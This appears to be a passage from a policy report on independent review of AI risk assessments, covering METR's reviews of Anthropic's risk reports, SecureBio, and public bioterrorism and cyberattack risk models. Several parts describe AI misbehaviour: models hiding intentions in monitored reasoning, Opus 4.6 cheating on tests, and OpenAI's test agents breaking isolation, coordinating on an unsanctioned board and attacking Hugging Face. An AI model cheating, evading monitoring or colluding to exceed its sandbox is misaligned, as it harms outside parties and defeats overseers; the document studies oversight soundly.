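The other objection is that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. This seems to me the most serious objection, because better survey data would not answer it. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later wrote in its August risk report that Claude had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

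### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied solely on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. Anthropic also privately gave METR information such as the typical mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, which METR considered meaningful but insufficient evidence.

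METR's own test results matter most for independence because Anthropic neither produced nor selected them. An outsider who had seen only the survey could not have checked Anthropic's account of its staff's opinions.

The months of public use after Anthropic released the model are also good evidence, but a reviewer advising on whether to release it would not have had them. METR says that without external evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and, if the answers were not reassuring enough, called some of its objections "critical", meaning likely to affect the key conclusion. The same argument might therefore have failed a review before release.

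The agreement is also rather loose. Neither METR nor Anthropic attaches a probability to "very low". METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the narrower claim that Opus 4.6's limitations are sufficient to consider the risk low.

### The original and updated versions

METR published two versions of the review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic will make two corrections. The first addresses what METR classed as a significant issue with the survey result. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so METR considers it more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The second correction is minor. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made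 the staff's answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

With these two points removed, METR no longer objects to how Anthropic presents its evidence, but it still objects to the reasoning and still finds the evidence inadequate. Neither correction required Anthropic to collect new evidence.

METR wrote the updated version in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, so it is not evidence that Anthropic made them. METR recommends that readers use the original, and says it will publish another version if Anthropic's public changes materially affect its opinions. The original is also the better record of what the review achieved, because the main text of the updated version describes the evidence as clearly presented and only an appendix mentions that Anthropic had at first counted a missing answer as a "no".

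### What METR saw and what Anthropic could change

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both on the risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own initiative, such as corrupting safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in both but disputed parts of the argument. It describes the terms on which it worked in appendices to all three reviews.

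| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 August to 28 October 2025, about ten weeks | 11 February to 12 March 2026, about four weeks | 6 March to 27 April 2026, about seven weeks, then publication in May |
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, evidence behind an earlier capability ruling, written answers, calls with staff | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, some monitoring results, survey questions and details of follow-up, plus material from the previous review |
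| Redactions in Anthropic's report | A few small ones, which METR thought justified | Five, which METR thought broadly justified | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess |
| Changes to METR's text at publication review | None | One minor issue reworded | None |
| Anthropic's general right to veto | None mentioned | Yes | Yes |

The pilot is the best example of what a reviewer can achieve by asking questions. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if they penalise a model in training for what it writes there, it may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that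 it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR had no data of its own on this point. It found the problem because it asked someone to check, and the developer's staff were willing to look and report an inconvenient answer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the whole exercise led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes to training that should make models' reasoning easier to monitor. They largely agree with the reviews but don't endorse every concern.

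Verification was more limited. To look for misrepresentations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic invited volunteers over its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the checklist. METR also received estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but could not directly verify them. When it released the pilot review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims in good faith and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process.

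A developer's private answers can also weaken a reviewer's confidence. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic told it that a set of experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the tasks but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments. Staff had then done a basic check of those environments by hand, which METR found largely reassuring.

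Readers know about these problems only because Anthropic allowed METR to publish them. METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit each review to Anthropic before publication. METR's informal understanding in the pilot was that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, not approve METR's conclusions. In both 2026 reviews, METR reports that Anthropic could require redactions, which METR would be free to point out, or veto publication altogether. Anthropic required one redaction, for which METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR says no major conclusion depended on the missing information. It wants to limit future publication review to redactions.

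If Anthropic had vetoed publication of one of the 2026 reviews, people would have noticed that it was missing, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout each review that it was reviewing the report. They would not have learned why it was missing, but its absence would have embarrassed Anthropic. Any developer that wants the protection of a veto could accept the same condition with little downside.

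METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its own six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would probably share little without such rules, but the rules also mean that fewer colleagues can check the reviewers' judgement, at least until the developer relaxes them, as Anthropic did late in the pilot.

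Even a fairly quick review can arrive late. By the time METR finished reviewing the automated research section, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither Anthropic's claims nor METR's review applied to it.

### Money and free access

METR was not paid for these reviews and says it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessment work. Its income comes from donations by foundations and individuals, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and, in small part, from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of companies that develop frontier models.

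METR does use what it calls "significant free tokens" for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for model use, so this is a gift in kind. The arrangement is long-standing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR disclosed that companies had provided compute credits and non-public access, and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing access. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that several developers gave it continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating a particular model.

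METR doesn't put a value on the tokens. Losing them would presumably hurt, but with enough donations METR could buy access to released models, whereas it couldn't buy unredacted reports, answers from staff or early access to unreleased models. METR therefore probably depends more on developers' goodwill than on their money, and refusing payment doesn't make it less dependent on that goodwill.

### What METR's criticism shows about its independence

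METR said publicly that Anthropic had not proved its case, even though Anthropic could have blocked the review. The published review is good evidence that METR will publish serious criticism of a company it relies on for access, and that Anthropic will tolerate it. A reviewer mainly concerned with keeping its access could have just called the survey "limited".

But METR endorsed Anthropic's rating in all three reviews, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who thought its latest model was dangerous. A developer might tolerate a reviewer who accepts its conclusion but criticises its argument, and behave differently when a finding of danger could delay a product or interest a regulator. The risk may have been very low each time, in which case an honest reviewer would have agreed with the rating.

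A reviewer could also go easy on a developer without noticing. METR has to decide whether an objection is significant or critical, and no measurement settles where the boundary lies. I see no sign that METR softened these decisions, and it says in the pilot review that the publication process did not change its conclusions or tone. It would still be useful to have a second reviewer who never expects to work with Anthropic grade the same objections.

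Critical findings are also weak evidence that the reviewer had independent facts. Most of METR's objections in May came from close reading, such as noticing that a form had too few options or that a conclusion did not follow from its premises. A good reader can find such faults using only the developer's documents, but can't find a survey that the developer ran and never mentioned. The Opus 4.6 sabotage review drew on more independent evidence. METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, against five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two. It weighed these results and other outside researchers' findings against Anthropic's claims about the model's good character.

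### SecureBio as supplier of tests and reviewer

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has the expertise to review them, and has written a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. Critics of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 cite that report as describing the minimum for an outside assessment. The assessor would see all the non-public data behind the risk determination, get answers to follow-up questions, and publish a conclusion.

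SecureBio's published principles for assessing models are firmer on editorial control than the terms METR accepted. SecureBio keeps control of its methods, analysis and public write-up. Developers see a report in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Its funding rules are looser than METR's, because it asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments. It discloses this funding and never lets it depend on the results.

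SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies from one developer to another, that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on outsiders' findings.

SecureBio also helps write the tests that Anthropic uses, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe building evaluation tools as a central focus of the group's work in 2025. When SecureBio reviews a risk report that relies on those tests, it is partly reviewing its own work. For example, a virology task might omit the laboratory step at which novices most often fail. Designers who thought the task complete when they wrote it would probably think so again when they reviewed a report that cited it. The test and the review would then share an error unrelated to payment.

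SecureBio does protect its tests in other ways, by keeping some questions entirely private, comparing models' results on these with their results on the rest, and forbidding companies to train on any of them. These measures help to detect whether a model has seen the questions before, but they would not show whether the questions were the wrong ones.

The double role also has a benefit, because the people who wrote a test are well placed to notice if a developer ran it with too few attempts or read too much into a score. A developer could keep that benefit by asking SecureBio to check how it used the tests and asking someone else to judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

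METR has a milder version of the problem. It prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and it says many companies have since based their policies on that idea. It now reviews reports that one of those companies writes under such a policy. METR also relied on its own test results when it endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in May, so an error in those results would have directly affected its verdict.

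### Reviews that Anthropic and its trustees did not seek

The outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, published in September 2026, shows that reviewers can identify possible flaws without special access. The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion based on the public evidence, but questioned a test in which Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of a comparable model, while human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The reviewers estimate that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated what the model could do with a larger budget.

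The critics could not settle the matter, but an assessor with access could have asked Anthropic how the score changed as the budget grew, or rerun the test with a larger budget. The critics found it highly concerning that Anthropic had not asked third parties to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or to verify its claims about them. Their evidence is that Anthropic disclosed no such assessment. That doesn't rule out a private one, but a private assessment would not have helped readers judge the test.

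Anthropic has not committed to getting such assessments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a review as long as METR's in the spring would take up a good part of the time between reports.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust also did not use its power to request an external review of the August 2026 report. thezvi writes that, as a trustee, he would at least request one next time. The Next Web lists external review first among the things that would settle its doubts about the report.

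The August report was a strong candidate for outside review. Besides disclosing the gap in the biological classifiers, Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's position is that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Such a model might have met the old one. The new threshold may be the better guide to danger, but a reader would want someone other than Anthropic to make that judgment.

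A review requested by the trustees would also have avoided one weakness of METR's arrangement, in which Anthropic, the company under review, decided whether there would be a review. If the trustees had also chosen the reviewer and held the only right to delay publication, Anthropic's managers could not have steered the process towards a friendly reviewer or a convenient section. The reviewer would still have needed Anthropic's staff to provide the evidence.

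### METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) is a different kind of work. It examines an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

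METR must have had detailed records of what the agents did, because it could not have counted the messages or described the agents' reasoning from a finished report by OpenAI. Such records are closer to raw evidence than the summaries of staff conversations METR received from Anthropic. The question was also narrower. METR reconstructed one event and did not judge whether OpenAI's risk is low or high. The investigation was brief, as its title says, and its completeness depends on the records. If OpenAI had failed to log some of the agents, METR might have had no way of knowing.

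Someone investigating an incident does have one advantage over someone reviewing a forecast, because other people may have seen the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and could compare METR's account with traces on its own systems. OpenAI may have controlled much of what METR saw of the agents' records, but it could not decide whether the attack became public. Nobody outside Anthropic had similar evidence for checking the survey answers of 16 employees.

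## AI risk models built without a developer's commission

Modellers who work only from published evidence don't need a developer's permission or a confidentiality agreement, and they can publish whatever they find. Two research organisations have worked this way to estimate the likelihood and scale of harm numerically, which Anthropic did not do in its February report on weapons. GovAI published a model of bioterrorism in 2025, and SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in December of that year. Public evidence supported much of their modelling, but neither organisation could find out how well developers' safeguards work, so both calculated the risk as if there were none.

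### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how much AI could raise the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on biological risk from AI.

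He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would want to try in a given year, the chance that a release would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. The table gives his central values for today and, after the arrow, for a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed when a randomised trial finds that AI enables ten more in every hundred science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory, and the second when AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

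| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, he gives a release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic and assumes an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

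Multiplying today's values gives 0.0081 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years, and a 0.16% annual chance of an epidemic. The values for a future with AI give a 1.14% chance. Righetti's simulations produce central estimates of 0.15% today (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (0.15% to about 13%).

Because the inputs are public, anyone can repeat this calculation, and doing so reveals a labelling error. Righetti's results tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the totals are roughly right only if it is the share who would succeed. Outsiders would probably never find the same error in a consultant's private model.

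The calculation also shows where the extra risk comes from. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's estimated risk, although fewer than one in a thousand people in the model have one. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%.

### Where GovAI's numbers come from

Righetti took his population figures mainly from American statistics and scaled them up to the world. To estimate how long would-be attackers persist before giving up, he studied past bomb plots and biological crimes, and checked his estimate against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. For practical obstacles, he used reference classes (sets of comparable past events). One database, for example, lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which 10 succeeded. He also interviewed specialists and drew on a survey of 46 experts and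 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

Righetti considers the evidence good on the number of people and on the death toll, for which natural pandemics are a guide, but poor on laboratory success, on how many people would want to try, and on whether a release would spread. The survey answers on laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude. Respondents split into two camps on whether a suitable virus exists, so Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He withheld some of the details because they are sensitive, so readers can't check the 20% figure, even though no developer restricted what he could publish.

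Part of the estimated increase arises because Righetti doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try an attack, on the assumption that it may appeal to more people once they expect it to work. Without that doubling, the central values give about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. Help with planning adds nothing to the total, because he assumes that it is roughly offset by the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage. Both guesses are reasonable and he states them openly, but a laboratory trial would not settle either.

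He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year today and 14,000 with AI, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year. The death figures appear to be medians, which are much lower than averages when a small chance of an enormous epidemic accounts for most of the risk. If the results are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), his ranges imply averages of about 8,000 and nearly 60,000. Anyone weighing the cost of safeguards against lives saved would want the averages.

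Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Righetti paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. He reports that their medians were similar to his, which is true for the level of risk, but they differed more on the effect of AI. The experts' median estimate of annual deaths rose from 5,000 without that effect to 7,000 with it. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it suggests 2,000 extra deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 12,000. He acknowledges that the reviewers had read his draft before answering, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than their disagreement. The report's page on GovAI's website gives different figures, with Righetti's estimate of the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

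### GovAI's independence

GovAI is a non-profit, and the report's acknowledgements mention no funder and no developer that commissioned the report or provided data. They thank 33 people for discussions and interviews but don't give their employers, so readers can't tell from the list whether any of them worked for a developer.

The acknowledgements show an overlap with Anthropic's advisers. One of the six paid experts was Rocco Casagrande of Deloitte, the firm that graded Anthropic's uplift trial. Righetti also thanks Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, which writes virology tests that Anthropic uses. In February, Anthropic cited GovAI for its claim that AI could materially raise the chance of biological attacks. None of this is improper, and with so few specialists it may be unavoidable. But if Anthropic's consultants and GovAI's model both underestimate the same danger, the shared experts could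 be the reason.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI took its approach from industries with longer experience of catastrophic risk. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their systems instead of designing each part. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. So even SaferAI, which builds outside models, would leave most of the modelling to developers. Jan and Charbel argue that published models can still influence how developers do this work, because the EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling.

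*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for turning a scenario into an estimate of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small firms.

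The team began by specifying the attacker, the target and the type of attack. In the ransomware scenario, criminals in the middle of a five-level scale of capability break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steal its data, lock its files and demand payment. The team then expressed the annual damage as a product:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

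To estimate the attack's chance of success, they divided it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that every stage had to succeed. In the third step of their method, they used police and industry data and past cases to estimate a baseline for a world without useful AI, and had a specialist review it.

The fourth step was to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The team considered more than twenty public benchmarks and settled on two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, which the AI model must find, exploit or repair. Experts then estimated the value of each factor in the ransomware model if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, the team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the factors from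 one expert at a time so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together.

### Nine experts and a simulated panel

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The ransomware model has ten factors, and each benchmark has five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers has 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts answered, discussed their differences online, and answered again.

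The experts' answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder. The team also tested whether experts with unusual views reported more uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts were very confident in outlying views. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

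According to SaferAI, this one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the others, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers. A group working without any developer's commission therefore relied on a developer's product for most of its estimates. Because the same model simulated all five experts, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

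Where the team could compare the two panels, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. In the ransomware model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The team had no human panel's answers to compare with the other eight models, so those models may contain a similar underestimate that the specialist's review missed.

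The team estimated that AI as of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It had chosen scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so this is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The two estimated decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, are partly an artefact of how the team calculates the average of an uncertain quantity, which is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, invented values of 1, 10 and 100 give an average of 23.5. If Claude keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8, and the estimated risk more than halves without any claim that AI makes attacks harder. Claude did narrow ranges in this way, though it also argued that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

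Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at present. They published them so that experts could say where they disagree.

### Two benchmarks as evidence of damage

One objection is that success at 80 test tasks is weak evidence of how much money criminals will extort. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or money), yet the largest estimated effect of current AI was in the phishing scenario, which is almost entirely social engineering. Claude justified that estimate by pointing to AI's skill at writing personalised emails, which neither benchmark measures. The estimate may be right, but it came from Claude's general knowledge rather than the indicators.

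Once an AI model can solve the hardest task on both Cybench and BountyBench, SaferAI's risk models can't register any further progress. In October 2025 the best systems solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The risk models also have no input for what many agents can do when they work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

SaferAI's researchers accept much of this. Some of their experts complained that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI plans to add more realistic tests on simulated networks, analysis of what AI models write during an attack, and records of real incidents. It has not yet compared its predictions with real losses. That comparison should be easier for cybercrime than for bioterrorism because cyberattacks are frequent.

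A more radical criticism is that modellers should describe an AI model to experts and ask how much damage it would cause, instead of dividing the problem into steps. An expert can then allow for effects that SaferAI's models leave out, because those models hold defences fixed and treat the factors as largely independent. For example, more criminals will take up ransomware if it becomes more profitable, and firms will improve their defences if losses mount. The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. They also want to know which step AI helps with most, which a single total doesn't show.

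The critics seem to be right about accuracy, at least until someone tests the two approaches against each other, as SaferAI hopes to do. But a total given without its intermediate steps would be hard for others to check. The mistake in GovAI's table was found only because Righetti had published every factor.

### What only developers know

The largest gap in both models is their treatment of safeguards, which better benchmarks would not fix. In the estimates with AI, Righetti assumes no further safeguards, and SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of an AI model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic, however, relies on its safeguards when it rates the risk from known weapons as "very low". A developer could therefore accept every number in the outside models and still call its product safe, and the modellers would have no evidence to contradict it.

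The table lists the main information that developers hold and shows how the two groups manage without it.

| Held by the developer | What a modeller could learn from it | What GovAI and SaferAI do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How many people seek help with attacks, and how far they get | Estimate attackers from past cases and expert opinion |
| Records of safeguard failures | How many attackers get past the protections, and for how long | Assume no protections |
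| Tests of unreleased models, and of released ones without safeguards | Whether AI has crossed a dangerous threshold | Posit the threshold, or use public benchmarks |
| Security incidents | Whether anyone has stolen a model or misused a key | Make no separate estimate |

Some of these records can overturn a careful estimate, as the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers did. Others would improve the ordinary inputs. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work use more privileged data. Their example is a study of attempted AI misuse that used incident records from Google's threat intelligence staff.

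GovAI's figures can be used to work out how much this ignorance matters. Suppose that some share of would-be attackers obtain unrestricted help from an AI model that has crossed Righetti's thresholds, while the rest get none. The annual chance of an epidemic is then 0.15% plus that share of the 0.9-point increase:

| Share who get unrestricted help | Annual chance of an epidemic | Part due to AI |
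|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.009 points |
| 10% | 0.24% | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 0.60% | 0.45 points |
| Everyone | 1.05% | 0.9 points |

An outsider may not know whether an unreleased model has crossed the thresholds either. Suppose the outsider can only put the probability that it has between 10% and 90%, and the share of attackers with unrestricted help between 1% and 50%. The part of the risk due to AI is then between 0.0009 and 0.4 percentage points, a 450-fold range. The total risk varies much less, from 0.15% to 0.56%, because most of the 0.15% would exist without AI.

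### Freedom against knowledge

How much an outside modeller loses by not having a developer's private information therefore depends on the question. For a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for epidemics, the total matters most, and that information would not narrow it much. Righetti's estimate with AI has a range spanning a factor of 85, before accounting for safeguards. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many people could make a virus, which spans a factor of about 24, and about how many of them would want to. The estimate already takes the result of a laboratory trial as given, and developers' logs give only a partial view of motives. Righetti notes that intelligence agencies may know more.

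A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model would add to the risk. An outside modeller knows too little to give a useful estimate, since the increase could be almost nothing or nearly half a percentage point a year.

Working for one developer also limits what risk modellers can estimate. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another company's model, so the share in the table depends on the weakest safeguards on the market, and no single developer has the records to estimate it. A public risk model is at least meant to cover all developers together. It also suits open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers have few usage logs and little control over safeguards once people have copied the model, so the assumption of unrestricted access is close to the truth.

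Independence also affected what the modellers were willing to publish. Righetti compares his results with OpenAI's own definition of "severe harm" and concludes that AI that crossed his thresholds would meet it. He gives the probabilities, the ranges and the reviewers' conflicting answers, and offers an online version where readers can enter their own values. A consultant could do the same only if the client agreed.

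Developers could make these public models much more useful by supplying the missing values. Anthropic has already published something close to one of them, its earlier expectation that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. If the same share of attackers got unrestricted help, the annual chance of an epidemic in GovAI's model would be between 0.24% and 0.33%. The share of days is only a rough stand-in for the share of attackers, but Anthropic has the records to make a better estimate. It could publish that estimate without revealing how any jailbreak works, and readers would then know which number they were taking on trust.

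## The commissioned study of gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2016

GovAI and SaferAI worked without a client. A decade earlier, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to model a similar danger, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. NIH had a clear interest in the answer because it funded the type of experiment that Gryphon was assessing. Gryphon's draft was public before the government settled its policy, so both supporters and opponents of the experiments could criticise it.

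### The dispute and the funding pause

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Microbiologists routinely run such experiments to learn what genes do, and most raise no safety concerns. The dispute is about the small number that make dangerous pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. It began when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams worked under an NIH award, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

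Supporters of gain-of-function experiments argue that they help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and develop vaccines. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that even a moderate-sized research programme would put many lives at risk, and that scientists should do such work only if safer methods can't deliver the same benefits.

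NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) reports that flu researchers voluntarily suspended some gain-of-function work in 2012. Safety incidents at several US federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived the debate over this research, though none of the incidents involved gain-of-function experiments. That October, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals.

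### NIH's several roles

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its official advisory panel on the subject, to recommend a policy. The board's first task was to advise on the design of a study of risks and benefits that NIH would commission to inform the board's recommendations.

CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that NIH awarded Gryphon a $1.1 million contract in March 2015, before NSABB had given its advice. The board unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015), which set out which pathogens, risks and benefits to consider, on 5 May. It dropped a few items before the vote so that Gryphon could cover the most likely concerns within the time and money available. Also at that day's meeting, Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented his plan.

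Having the board set the scope was a safeguard, because NIH could not pick a convenient question. But NIH funded the research being assessed and paid Gryphon to model its risks. The NIH office that administered the board also managed the whole process, supervised Gryphon, and relayed communications between Gryphon and the board, which would judge the results.

Gryphon had eight months to complete the study. Its draft, dated 8 December 2015, was 1,001 pages long, and the board discussed it on 7 and 8 January 2016. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to comment on the draft and examined only the chapter on accidents. The final report came out in April.

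### How the accident model worked

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes the risk of an accident as a product:

chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak.

Gryphon estimated the first factor with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of human error and equipment failure that could cause it. For the second, it used a branching-process model, which follows an outbreak from each infected person to the people they infect and allows for measures such as isolating patients. For the third, it used a standard epidemic model that tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. Gryphon accounted for uncertainty in the inputs with Monte Carlo simulation.

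*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the draft's figures for seasonal flu. About 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of local outbreaks would become a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%, or one pandemic for every 250 infected laboratory workers.

Gryphon still had to estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. It used published studies where it could and interviewed laboratory staff, safety professionals and public health practitioners. Only the researchers could say how often they ran ferret experiments or how much virus they handled. Human error turned out to matter most. In one set of scenarios, a person was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

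Hardly anyone had measured human error in laboratories. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports finding only one source of error rates taken directly from biological laboratories, and the study it cites is about animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. Gryphon therefore borrowed most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Technicians in protective suits may make mistakes at a different rate from reactor operators, but nobody had the data to check.

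### Relative and absolute risk

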